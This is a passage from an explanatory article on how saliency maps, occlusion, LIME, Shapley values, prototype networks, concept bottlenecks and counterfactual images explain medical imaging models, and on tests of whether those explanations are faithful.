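$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the gradients for the first map are 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, which average 0.5. The gradients for the second are −0.1, −0.5, −0.3 and −0.7, which average −0.4. The weighted sum is

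$$0.5A^1 - 0.4A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2.0 & -0.4 \\ -0.2 & -2.0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\longrightarrow\quad L = \begin{pmatrix} 2.0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The radiologist sees one warm corner at the upper left. The lower right corner counted against pneumonia as strongly as the upper left counted for it, but on the heat map it looks the same as a region that had no effect. The four cells add up to −0.6 before the method removes the negative values, so in this rough tally the evidence against pneumonia outweighs the evidence for it.

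Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because those probably belong to other objects in the image, and they found that maps without this step located objects less well. This step makes less sense for a diagnosis than for a photograph of a dog and a cat, because a doctor wants to see the evidence against pneumonia as well as the evidence for it. Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a variant that reverses the sign of the gradients. In the example, it would show 0.4 at the upper right, 0.2 at the lower left and 2.0 at the lower right. A hospital could display both maps side by side.

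The averaging step can lose information too. If a pattern raises the score in the upper half of the image and lowers it equally in the lower half, its gradients average to zero and the pattern does not appear on the map.

Grad-CAM needs one forward pass through the network and a partial backward pass, so it takes about as little computation as a plain gradient. It is also easier to apply than its predecessor, CAM, which works only for networks that average their last feature maps directly before the output.

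Grad-CAM maps have low resolution. CheXNet halves the width and height of its grid five times, from 224 by 224 pixels to 7 by 7 cells, so each cell in its Grad-CAM maps covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. If the X-ray shows 35 cm of the patient's chest from side to side, a cell is 5 cm wide. A lung nodule 1 cm across fills roughly 3% of its cell. Because the map has only one value per cell, it cannot show where in the cell the nodule lies.

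The software then stretches the 7 by 7 grid over the 224-pixel image and blends neighbouring cells. One warm cell turns into a smooth blob that fades out about 5 cm from its centre. The blob's shape comes from the blending, although it looks like an outline of something in the lung. An earlier layer gives a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from earlier layers were much worse at distinguishing one object from another.

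Even a heat map too coarse to show exact outlines can reveal which part of an image a model relies on. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses in pictures from an image search, and it got 82% right on new pictures. The maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added pictures of male nurses and female doctors, accuracy on a more balanced set rose to 90%.

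A well-placed map implies little about the network's prediction. In another experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and either animal almost none. The Grad-CAM maps for the two animals still marked the right places. They present this as robustness, but it also means that software can draw a convincing pneumonia map for an X-ray to which the network gives almost no chance of pneumonia.

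Researchers have since proposed many variants. The radiology review *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes Grad-CAM++, which better handles several instances of the same finding, and Score-CAM, which uses no gradients. Score-CAM masks the image with each feature map and weights the map by the resulting change in the output.

### Occlusion

A more direct way to find out whether a region matters is to cover it. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. If $f(x)$ is the output for the full image and $f(x_{\setminus R})$ the output with region $R$ covered, the region's attribution is

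$$a_R = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus R})$$

Occlusion scores a region of an image by how much the predicted probability falls when the region is covered. If covering a patch of lung lowers the pneumonia probability from 0.82 to 0.30, the patch scores 0.52. A negative score means that covering the region raises the probability, so occlusion also shows evidence against a diagnosis, which Grad-CAM discards.

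Zeiler and Fergus tested a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball. When the square covered the dog's face but not the ball, the network's top label changed to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to the lettering, but covering the wheel changed the output most. A pattern can therefore produce a strong response inside a network without affecting the result much.

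Each position of the square requires a new run through the network. A 32-pixel square that moves 16 pixels at a time has 13 by 13 positions on a 224-pixel image, so one map takes 169 runs. A large square blurs the location of a nodule, while a small one may leave most of a patch of pneumonia visible at every position.

Occlusion fails when the image contains the same evidence twice. For example, a model might give a patient with pneumonia in both lungs a predicted probability of 0.82. If the software covers either lung, the other keeps the probability at 0.80. Each lung therefore gets an attribution of only 0.02, and the map is nearly blank, although covering both lungs would lower the probability to 0.10.

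### LIME

To detect such effects, software has to hide several regions at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed a way to do this in 2016 under the name LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). As *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes it, the software divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and makes many copies of the image with different patches hidden. It runs the network on every copy. Then it fits a simple model that predicts the network's output from which patches were visible:

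$$g(z) = w_0 + \sum_j w_j z_j$$

where $z_j$ is 1 if patch $j$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The weight $w_j$ becomes the patch's attribution. Copies that resemble the original image count for more in the fit.

Suppose an X-ray has only two regions that matter, A and B, and the network gives these outputs:

| Visible regions | Output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| A only | 0.4 |
| B only | 0.2 |
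| A and B | 0.9 |

If all four copies count equally, the best fit is $g = 0.5z_A + 0.3z_B$. It is wrong by 0.1 on every copy because a sum of two separate contributions cannot reproduce the jump when both regions are visible.

The result depends on how LIME weights the copies. If a copy's weight halves with each hidden region, the attributions become 0.57 and 0.37. If the copy with both regions hidden counts for almost nothing, they approach 0.7 and 0.5, the values occlusion would give. Only a LIME setting differs between the three cases, not the network. The number and shape of the superpixels are also settings, and they are hard to choose for X-rays because an infection often has no sharp edge, so the software may split it in two or merge half of it with a rib. With dozens of superpixels, LIME can test only a random sample of the possible copies, so a second run may produce a somewhat different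 map.

LIME needs no access to the inside of the model, so a hospital could apply it to a commercial product as long as it can submit images and read the scores. But LIME typically has to run the model hundreds or thousands of times per image. Sundararajan and colleagues add that it can miss an important input, just as a plain gradient does, if the altered copies of the image all lie in a range where the model's output is flat.

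### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint gain fairly among the players who produced it. Here the players are regions of the image and the gain is the rise in the output. The software reveals the regions one at a time, credits each with the change it causes, and averages over every possible order. For a region $i$ among $n$ regions, with $v(S)$ the output when only the set $S$ is visible,

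$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Regions A and B in the table can be added in two orders. If A comes first, it raises the output from 0.1 to 0.4 and is credited with 0.3, and B then raises it to 0.9 and is credited with 0.5. If B comes first, it is credited with 0.1 and A with 0.7. The averages are 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, which add up to the total rise of 0.8. Occlusion would give A 0.7 and B 0.5, a total of 1.2, because it credits each region with their full joint effect.

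Shapley values also solve the problem of the two infected lungs. Whichever lung is added first gets 0.70 and the other gets 0.02, so each averages 0.36 and both show up on the map.

However, a Shapley value does not separate what a region adds on its own from what it adds in combination with others. Region B's value of 0.3 consists of the 0.1 it adds on its own and 0.2 from its half of a 0.4 effect that appears only when both regions are visible. A radiologist who sees 0.3 on region B might look there for a finding that is suspicious by itself, and there may be none.

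The computation needed to average over every order grows quickly with the number of regions. Twenty regions have about a million possible combinations, and each additional region doubles that number. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that for an image of 100 by 100 pixels, even a single order takes 10,000 runs of the model if each pixel is treated separately. Software therefore groups pixels into regions and estimates the values from a sample of combinations. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is the best-known family of such tools. It can also average its attributions over many patients to describe the model as a whole.

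Integrated gradients and Shapley values both divide up the whole output, but they can divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assign all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one at every step between the baseline and the actual inputs. Shapley values assign half to each input, because neither raises the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is "somewhat subjective".

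### What replaces a hidden region?

Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values all require the software to replace the hidden region with something, because a network like CheXNet cannot accept an image with missing pixels. The network then responds to the replacement as part of the image.

Suppose the software covers a piece of healthy lung with a mid-grey square. Healthy lung is dark on an X-ray, so the square makes that part brighter, as pneumonia would. The network's predicted probability of pneumonia might rise from 0.10 to 0.25. The map would then show the healthy lung as strong evidence against pneumonia, when the network had only reacted to the square. A black square can instead look like air where there should be tissue. Both squares also have sharp, straight edges, which a network may have learned to associate with pacemakers and other devices.

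Blurring the region avoids the sharp edges but removes only fine detail. A small nodule disappears, while a large white patch stays almost as visible, so the software underestimates the patch's effect. Developers can also have a generative model fill the gap with realistic lung tissue. The result looks like a real X-ray, but the attribution depends on what the generative model drew.

Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a score may drop simply because the network was never trained on such an image. They suspect that the unusual combinations in the Shapley calculation cause such errors, and the half-faded X-rays in their own method may too. They could not find an experiment that separates the effects of an unnatural image from faults in the model and faults in the attribution method. This is one reason it is hard to test whether a map is faithful.

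### Vision transformers

Many newer imaging models are vision transformers, which do not build their output from convolutional feature maps. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) reports a notable rise in transformer and attention-based designs in 2023. A typical vision transformer cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. In each layer, it computes attention weights that determine how much information each patch receives from every other patch.

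Developers often display these attention weights as a heat map, which takes almost no extra computation because the network already calculates them. But a high weight shows only that information flowed from a patch, and that information may have lowered the score. Information can also bypass attention, because each layer passes its input on directly too. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection in 2017 about an older kind of language network, arguing that attention alone gives an incomplete picture.

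Gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion, LIME and Shapley values work on a transformer without modification, because they need only its inputs, outputs and gradients. For Grad-CAM, developers have to arrange the patches of a late layer back into a 14 by 14 grid and treat it as a set of feature maps. When a method hides regions of the image, developers can leave patches out of a transformer's input instead of painting over them. This avoids the grey square, but a network that always received all 196 patches in training may still respond oddly when some are missing.

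### When the maps disagree

For the toy model $x_1 x_2$ at (2, 3), plain gradients give 3 and 2, integrated gradients from a zero baseline give 3 and 3, and occlusion with zeros gives 6 and 6. All of these results are correct, because the methods measure different things. On real images the differences can be large. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion on 2,510 photographs and found a rank correlation of 0.254, where 1 means the two methods rank the regions identically and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. Of the other maps they tested, only their own more detailed version of Grad-CAM agreed more closely with occlusion, at 0.261.

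*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* advises radiologists to expect small differences between maps but to take large ones seriously, such as when one map marks a mass in the lung and another marks the edge of the image. It warns against picking the map that fits one's own impression, because that map then only confirms what the radiologist already believed. It recommends consulting validation data, reporting the discrepancy to the vendor or the hospital's informatics team, and judging the case without relying on either map. Radiologists whose software displays only one map are unlikely to face this choice.

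### How often researchers use and check these methods

Fotopoulos and colleagues reviewed 371 studies from 2017 to 2024 that applied explainable AI to radiological images of cancer. Only 8 mainly used plain X-rays, so the review's figures mostly describe CT, MRI, ultrasound and mammography.

Post hoc explanations alone appeared in 305 studies. Of these, 163 relied on visual maps, including 73 that used Grad-CAM or CAM. Another 111 scored the importance of individual inputs, mostly with SHAP and only 3 with LIME. The choice varied with the type of scan. Among mammography studies, 19 of 46 used Grad-CAM and 3 used SHAP, whereas among CT studies, 50 of 139 used SHAP and 29 used Grad-CAM. One likely reason is that the models in many SHAP studies worked from measurements that software had taken from the scan, such as a tumour's volume or texture, rather than from pixels. SHAP ranked those measurements,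 which mean more to a doctor than single pixels do.

Only 193 of the 371 studies, or 52%, reported any validation of their explanations. The most common approach, used in 104 studies, was to ask doctors or other users whether the explanations made sense, which measures plausibility. Ten studies used quantitative metrics, but Fotopoulos and colleagues note that most of these metrics measured the model's predictions, not its explanations. Fewer than a third of the studies that used SHAP had experts check whether the results agreed with clinical reasoning.

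Even fewer studies, 45 (12%), reported building their model fully or partly into a decision support system. The share rose from 6% of the studies published up to 2023 to 17% of those from 2024. A further 69 studies from 2024 described doing so as a plan or a possibility.

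## How do explanations by similar cases, clinical concepts and altered images work?

A heat map can show that a model's output depended on a mass in the breast, but not which property of the mass mattered. A radiologist considering a biopsy usually knows where the mass is and wants to know what its edge looks like. A sharp edge suggests a benign lump, while a spiculated edge, with thin spikes running into the surrounding tissue, suggests cancer. A heat map could highlight both masses in the same way.

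Other kinds of explanation are meant to supply the missing property. The software can show similar past cases, compare parts of the image with learned examples, score named clinical features, or alter the image until the output changes.

### Similar past cases

A network's last layers reduce each image to a list of numbers. CheXNet, for example, averages each of its last 1,024 feature maps into one number and computes its output from those 1,024 numbers. A retrieval system stores such lists for past patients whose diagnoses are known. When a new X-ray arrives with the list $h$, the software computes its distance from every stored list $h'$:

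$$d(h,h') = \sqrt{\sum_k (h_k - h'_k)^2}$$

The system then displays the nearest stored cases with their diagnoses. Suppose each X-ray is represented by only three numbers, and the new one is (2, 1, 4). A stored pneumonia case at (2, 2, 4) is at a distance of 1 and a healthy patient's X-ray at (5, 1, 0) is at a distance of 5, so the radiologist sees the pneumonia case first.

Radiologists had such systems long before deep learning. *IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) cites one from 1995 and another from 2000 that compared findings in mammograms to help with biopsy decisions. A doctor can see why two cases match when a system compares findings, but not when it compares a network's internal numbers. If the third number in the example responds to signs of a portable X-ray machine, the two nearest patients may have little in common except that both were too ill to leave their beds,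 yet the radiologist may still see a resemblance between their lungs.

The distance also weights all the numbers equally, whereas the network's last layer can weight them differently. If that layer gives the second number a weight of 5 and the third a weight of zero, a difference of 1 in the second number changes the score by 5, while a difference of 4 in the third has no effect. The nearest case by this distance may therefore not be the one with the most similar score.

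A system that always displays the five nearest cases will do so even when none closely resembles the current patient's. For example, it would match the first patient with a new disease to patients with previously known diseases. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* advises radiologists to check whether the stored cases represent their own patients.

### Prototype networks

A prototype network computes its prediction by comparing the input with examples, whereas retrieved cases usually play no part in the prediction. Chen, Li and colleagues introduced a well-known prototype network, ProtoPNet, in 2019. It worked well on photographs of birds, and Barnett and colleagues adapted it to masses in mammograms.

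Their network, IAIA-BL, converts an image of a mass into a grid of 14 by 14 cells with 512 numbers in each cell. It compares every cell with 11 prototypes, which are also lists of 512 numbers. Four prototypes represent circumscribed (sharp) edges, three represent indistinct (blurred) edges and four represent spiculated edges. The network computes the squared distance $d$ between a cell and a prototype and converts it into a similarity:

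$$s = \log\frac{d+1}{d+\epsilon}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, a distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of 2.4, and a distance of 4 gives 0.2. For each prototype, the network averages the nine highest similarities in the grid. It then combines the 11 averages into three scores, one for each type of edge.

During training, the program replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a real training image, so the software can show the radiologist the patch of mammogram the prototype came from. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) also recommends prototypes that correspond to real patients, because the software can then display those patients' medical records.

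IAIA-BL computes the probability of cancer from the three edge scores alone. With $c$ for circumscribed, $i$ for indistinct and $s$ for spiculated, the formula is

$$p = \sigma\!\left(\frac{-16c - 10i + 6s - 155}{100}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the formula that converts a score into a probability, as in CheXNet.

If a mass scores 20 for spiculated and −10 for each of the other types, the formula gives a 90% probability of malignancy. If the 20 is for circumscribed instead, the probability is 1.3%, below the 2% threshold for recommending a biopsy. A radiologist who sees no spikes in the highlighted patch therefore knows to doubt the spiculated score.

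Barnett and colleagues first tried ProtoPNet without changes. It was accurate on validation images but relied on medically irrelevant regions. A radiologist then marked the relevant part of the mass's edge on 30 images, and training penalised high similarities elsewhere. In the final network, an average of 94% of the highest-valued pixels on the similarity maps lay on the mass, compared with 51% for the original ProtoPNet and 45% for Grad-CAM maps of an ordinary network. However, only 41% lay on the part of the edge the radiologist considered relevant.

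The final network classified edges about as well as the ordinary network. For cancer, Barnett and colleagues measured the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen malignant mass scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. It was 0.84 for IAIA-BL, 0.87 for the ordinary network and 0.91 for radiologists, who had more information. With only 75 test masses, the difference between the two networks could be due to chance. A greater limitation is that IAIA-BL has no prototype for obscured edges, the most common type in the data (579 of 1,136 masses). Barnett and colleagues excluded these masses, which usually call for further imaging.

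A prototype network typically fails when the patch and the prototype are similar in a way that the radiologist can't see or doesn't expect. For example, the software may display two patches that both contain spikes when the network matched them on brightness. The similarity scores are part of the network's calculation, but they may depend on pixels outside the patch on the screen, so the display can make the evidence look more local than it is. In VGG-16, the network that IAIA-BL started from, each cell in the 14 by 14 grid covers a square 16 pixels across in a 224-pixel image, but can depend on a square up to 196 pixels across.

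Later developers have changed the design in several ways. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026) describes ProtoTree, which arranges the prototypes in a decision tree, and PIP-Net, in which prototypes can only add to a score. It also describes methods that extract prototypes from an already trained model, so developers don't need to build a new one. *ProtoGTX* (2026) applies prototypes to microscope slides of breast tissue, with seven classes that represent stages of cancer. On one malignant slide, the prototype for invasive cancer identified a tumour region that overlapped with pathologists' markings. A single representative slide is weak evidence that the prototypes work in general. *FunnyNodules* (2025) offers a stricter test, using images with known attributes so that researchers can count how often the selected prototype has the correct attribute value or an adjacent one.

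### Named clinical features

A radiologist has to work out what an image patch and its prototype have in common. In a concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, developers instead name the relevant features, or concepts, in advance. The model predicts a score for each concept and then computes the diagnosis from those scores.

In *MICA*, Bie, Luo and Chen (2024) built a model of this kind for skin lesions. One of their datasets contains 827 close-up images of melanomas and nevi (ordinary moles), with labels for concepts dermatologists use, such as irregular streaks and a blue-whitish veil. Before adding the diagnosis step, they trained the image network to match each image with a language model's representation of the concepts in that image. The final layer multiplies each concept score by a weight and adds the results, so a dermatologist can see how much each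 concept contributed.

A small invented model with three concepts shows what happens when a clinician corrects a score:

$$z = 2.0\,(\text{streaks}) + 1.5\,(\text{dots}) + 2.5\,(\text{veil}) - 2.5, \qquad p = \sigma(z)$$

The model scores a lesion 0.1 for irregular streaks, 0.9 for irregular dots and 0.1 for a blue-whitish veil. With these scores, $z$ is −0.70 and the probability of melanoma is 33%, so the model predicts a nevus. The dermatologist sees streaks at the lesion's edge and changes the first score to 1. This raises $z$ to 1.10 and the probability to 75%, so the model now predicts melanoma. A clinician who disagrees with a heat map can't correct the prediction this way, because a heat map has no score to change.

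Bie and colleagues report a case in which replacing the model's score for "irregular streaks" with the true label changed the prediction from nevus to melanoma, the correct diagnosis. They took the true label from the dataset, so the case doesn't show that a dermatologist would have noticed the mistake. The model was wrong about streaks in 29% of test images, so there would be many such mistakes to correct.

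In another case, Bie and colleagues set a correct score for "irregular dots and globules" to zero, and the prediction changed from melanoma to nevus. They present this as evidence that the diagnosis depends on the concepts. It also means that a dermatologist who wrongly removes a finding can turn a correct diagnosis into a missed cancer.

The bottleneck reduced accuracy only slightly. On the same dataset, the model diagnosed 82.2% of lesions correctly, compared with 83.9% for a version that predicted the diagnosis directly from image features.

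### When information leaks past the concepts

A concept score can carry information about things other than the concept, which researchers call leakage. Suppose two lesions have no streaks, and the model gives them streak scores of 0.05 and 0.40. A dermatologist would read both as "no streaks", but the final layer receives the exact numbers, and the higher one may mean that the lesion has another sign of melanoma that isn't on the list of concepts, or that the photograph contains a ruler.

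Leakage is a risk when developers train the concept scores and the diagnosis together, as Bie and colleagues did for the last two layers of MICA. Their training program minimises

$$\text{loss} = \text{concept error} + \beta \times \text{diagnosis error}$$

The program can score streaks slightly too high if this makes the diagnosis more accurate. The benefit is greater when the list of concepts is incomplete, because the diagnosis then depends on information that has no score of its own. Bie and colleagues tested faithfulness by setting high concept scores to zero, and diagnostic accuracy fell. This shows that the diagnosis depends on the scores, but accuracy would also fall if the scores contained leaked information.

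Leakage also makes the effects of corrections unpredictable. If the dermatologist changes 0.40 to 0, the correction is right about the streaks but deletes the hidden sign of melanoma, which may make the diagnosis worse.

Barnett and colleagues reduced this risk by training the cancer layer only after finishing the edge classifier, so the cancer labels could not influence the edge scores. Even then, a score may carry extra information, because a network that learns to recognise spikes from images may also respond to whatever tends to accompany them. Developers can remove most of this extra information by rounding every score to 0 or 1 before the diagnosis step, but a faint streak then counts as much as an obvious one.

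### Concept vectors for existing models

Most hospital models have no concept layer, but developers can still test them for a concept with TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in 2018. To find out whether a lung model uses spiculation, they collect images of nodules with spikes and a comparison set without them. They run both sets through the model, record the numbers at one of its inner layers, and fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets using these numbers. The concept vector $v$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the side with spikes.

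The next step is to measure whether moving in that direction raises the model's score for cancer. For an image with inner numbers $h$ and score $S$, the sensitivity is

$$\nabla_h S \cdot v$$

If the gradient is (1.0, −0.5) and the vector is (0.8, 0.6), the sensitivity is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so a little more spiculation would raise the score. The TCAV result is the share of images in a class that have a positive sensitivity. If 80 of 100 malignant nodule images do, the result is 0.8. Because the result depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, 80 tiny effects give the same result as 80 large ones.

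The result describes the model's behaviour across a class of images, so it helps developers more than a radiologist with one patient. The sensitivity for a single image is also available. The result also depends on the example images. If most of the spiculated nodules came from one hospital's scanner, the vector will partly reflect the characteristics of that scanner's images, and developers may conclude that the model relies on spikes when it is responding to those characteristics.

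*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* also describes an automated version, ACE, which cuts images into segments and groups those that the network represents similarly. This saves developers from collecting examples, but an expert still has to decide what each group represents. Bie and colleagues doubt that automatically discovered concepts suit healthcare, because their meaning can be unclear.

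### Altered images

A counterfactual image shows how a scan would have to change for the model's output to change. For a mammogram that a model rates as high risk, it might show the same breast with a smaller, smoother lump. In principle, the software looks for the image $x'$ closest to the original $x$ that receives a different prediction:

$$\min_{x'}\ d(x,x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{class}(x') \neq \text{class}(x)$$

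If the software can change any pixel, it can often find a change that reverses the prediction but is too faint to see. Such an image shows that the model is fragile, but a radiologist can't learn from it which findings matter. Developers therefore usually add a generative model, which restricts the search to images that look realistic.

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, used a simple one for chest X-rays, called an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an X-ray $x$ into a list of 4,608 numbers, $z$, and its decoder $D$ rebuilds the image from the list. The software computes how the classifier's output $f$ would respond to a change in each of these numbers, and shifts the list in that direction:

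$$z_\lambda = z + \lambda\,\frac{\partial f(D(z))}{\partial z}, \qquad x'_\lambda = D(z_\lambda)$$

For a classifier that detects an enlarged heart, a positive $\lambda$ should make the heart bigger and a negative one should make it smaller. The software displays the images as a short animation.

The result depends on the autoencoder as well as the classifier. When Cohen and colleagues kept the same classifier but used a much shorter list of numbers in the autoencoder, small structures such as ribs disappeared. With a longer list, the changes became spotty and no longer clearly altered the size of the heart.

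Cohen and colleagues also showed two radiologists 240 positive predictions, half of which were false, with conventional heat maps and with the new method's animations. On a five-point scale, the animations raised the radiologists' confidence in correct predictions by 0.15. Their confidence in false predictions rose by a statistically insignificant 0.04, although Cohen and colleagues had expected it to fall.

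More powerful generators make sharper images. *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network draws images and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues, 2025) used a diffusion model for photographs of the retina. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images in many small steps, here 1,000. To create a counterfactual, the software adds noise to a patient's photograph up to the halfway point and then removes it. At each step, it shifts the image towards a higher score for the desired diagnosis, while a penalty keeps it close to the original. Each image takes over a minute on a powerful graphics processor.

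Ophthalmologists and AI researchers asked to find the altered photograph among three succeeded 36% of the time, barely more than the 33% expected from guessing. Five ophthalmologists also graded altered photographs for diabetic retinopathy about as accurately as real ones (78% versus 81%), although Ilanchezian and colleagues had selected altered photographs that looked realistic.

But a realistic picture can include changes that the classifier did not need. With a strong penalty, some lesions remained visible in photographs that were supposed to look healthy. With a weak penalty, the lesions disappeared but the blood vessels changed too. An ophthalmologist who compared the original and altered photographs might conclude that the classifier uses the vessels, when the diffusion model had just redrawn them.

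The lesions raise a similar problem. When Ilanchezian and colleagues used only their ordinary classifier to guide the diffusion model, the added lesions were hardly noticeable. To make them clear, they combined the ordinary classifier with a second, less accurate one that they had trained to resist tiny changes to its input. The visible lesions therefore partly reflect the second classifier, which makes them a less reliable guide to what the ordinary classifier needed, though they are useful for teaching students what retinopathy looks like.

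*Explaining 3D Computed Tomography Classifiers with Counterfactuals* (2025) reports the same difficulty. Its method cannot guarantee that only the features used by the classifier will change, because the generative model may tie those features to unrelated ones. For instance, if many patients with large hearts in the training data had pacemakers, a request for a larger heart might also add a pacemaker to the image. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) also notes that an external encoder can introduce bias if it isn't aligned with the classifier.

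Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, alter images without a generative model. For a brain scan classified as healthy, their software finds the most similar scan that the classifier labels as a tumour. It identifies a small set of pixels in that scan sufficient to produce the tumour label. It then shifts the pixel values in a small area of the original scan towards those values until the prediction changes.

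On brain scans, 85% of these edits changed the prediction while staying within a strict limit on the distance from the original. The GAN and diffusion edits were further from the original. Many of the GAN's images resembled one another more than the original scans did, which suggests that it had learned one standard alteration. However, the edits by Kelly and colleagues need not look like disease. If a meaningless grey patch is enough to produce the label "tumour", it exposes a weakness in the model but doesn't help a radiologist judge whether the patient has a tumour. Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful.

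*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that combines altered images with named concepts. The user switches a concept on or off, and the diffusion model redraws the relevant regions. The classifier is built into the diffusion model, so the user doesn't have to trust a separate one, but the method can't directly explain a classifier that a hospital has already bought.

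### What a clinician can check, and what labels it takes

The methods differ in what a clinician can compare with the patient's scan and in how much work experts must do beforehand.

| Method | What the clinician can check | Labels required |
|---|---|---|
| Similar cases | Whether the retrieved patients have the same findings, and whether their diagnoses agree | A diagnosis for each stored case |
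| Prototype network | Whether the highlighted patch resembles the prototype and shows the relevant finding | A class label for each training image; for IAIA-BL, also markings on 30 images |
| Concept bottleneck | Whether each named feature is present | Usually every chosen feature for each training image, as well as diagnoses |
| Counterfactual image | Whether the changes make medical sense, and whether anything unrelated changed | None beyond those used to train the classifier, but often many images for the generator |

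Concept bottlenecks give the clinician the most specific statements to check, such as "this lesion has irregular streaks", which a dermatologist can accept or reject. They also usually need the most labelling. Once the concept labels exist, fewer diagnosis labels may be enough. When Bie and colleagues trained MICA's final layers with a tenth of the images, its accuracy on the melanoma dataset fell only from 82.2% to 76.9%. Concept vectors need labels only for the example images, but they don't give the clinician a score to correct. A counterfactual image is harder to check because it shows a patient who doesn't exist. The clinician can judge whether the alteration is plausible, but not whether it was needed to change the classifier's output.

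Even a named feature can be hard to verify by eye. Barnett and colleagues cite earlier studies in which radiologists' agreement on the edges of breast masses ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If a radiologist rejects a model's "spiculated" label, the model may be wrong, but another radiologist might have accepted the label.

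## Do the explanations show what the model actually used?

A radiologist can judge whether the area marked by a heat map looks like pneumonia, but not whether the model used that area. Researchers can investigate this by changing the model or the image and seeing how the map and the score change. They mostly use four tests: randomising the model's weights, deleting the highlighted pixels, retraining the model, and comparing the map with outlines drawn by radiologists. A method can pass one of these tests and fail another, and the comparison with radiologists' outlines doesn't measure whether the model used the marked area.

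### Randomising the weights

If a method produces the same saliency map for a trained network and one with random weights, the map can't reflect what the trained network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, using networks trained on photographs, pictures of clothing and handwritten digits. They replaced the weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared each new map with the original.

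Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the model's layers. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each layer on the way back to the pixels, failed. Its maps stayed the same however many layers were randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, failed too. The researchers also ran an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using any model, and its output looked strikingly similar to the maps that failed. A map that highlights edges can look convincing on an X-ray because radiologists also look at the edges of a lesion.

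Integrated gradients had a mixed result. After several of the model's layers were randomised, a person could still make out the photographed bird in the attribution map, although the signs of the attributions became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately. The method multiplies each averaged gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the image remains visible in the map. Software that displays only the size of each attribution hides the change in signs.

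Passing this test proves little. A program that drew a warm spot at a position calculated from the sum of the weights would pass easily and explain nothing. Failing seems more informative, but a method can fail one version of the test and pass another. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), including Adebayo, repeated the test on chest X-rays, and this time guided backpropagation passed. A method passed if a patient's maps from the trained and random networks were less alike than the maps of two randomly chosen patients. That condition may be easy to meet, since chest X-rays all have much the same layout.

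*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) also found that the result depends on the images and the task. It used composite pictures in which only one of the objects determined the label, so the correct explanation was known. Guided backpropagation also passed on these pictures. The 2018 result is therefore a good reason to test a method on the kind of images the hospital uses, but not to reject it for all uses.

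### Deleting the highlighted pixels

The deletion test is more direct. The software removes the patches with the highest attributions first and records the model's probability after each step. If the model relied on those patches, the probability should fall quickly. With $f_0$ as the original probability and $f_k$ as the probability after step $k$ of $n$, the usual summary is the area under the curve:

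$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{f_{k-1}+f_k}{2}$$

Suppose the probability falls from 0.82 to 0.30, 0.20, 0.16 and 0.10 in four steps with one map, and from 0.82 to 0.80, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.10 with another. The areas under the two curves are 0.28 and 0.59, so the first map is more faithful by this measure.

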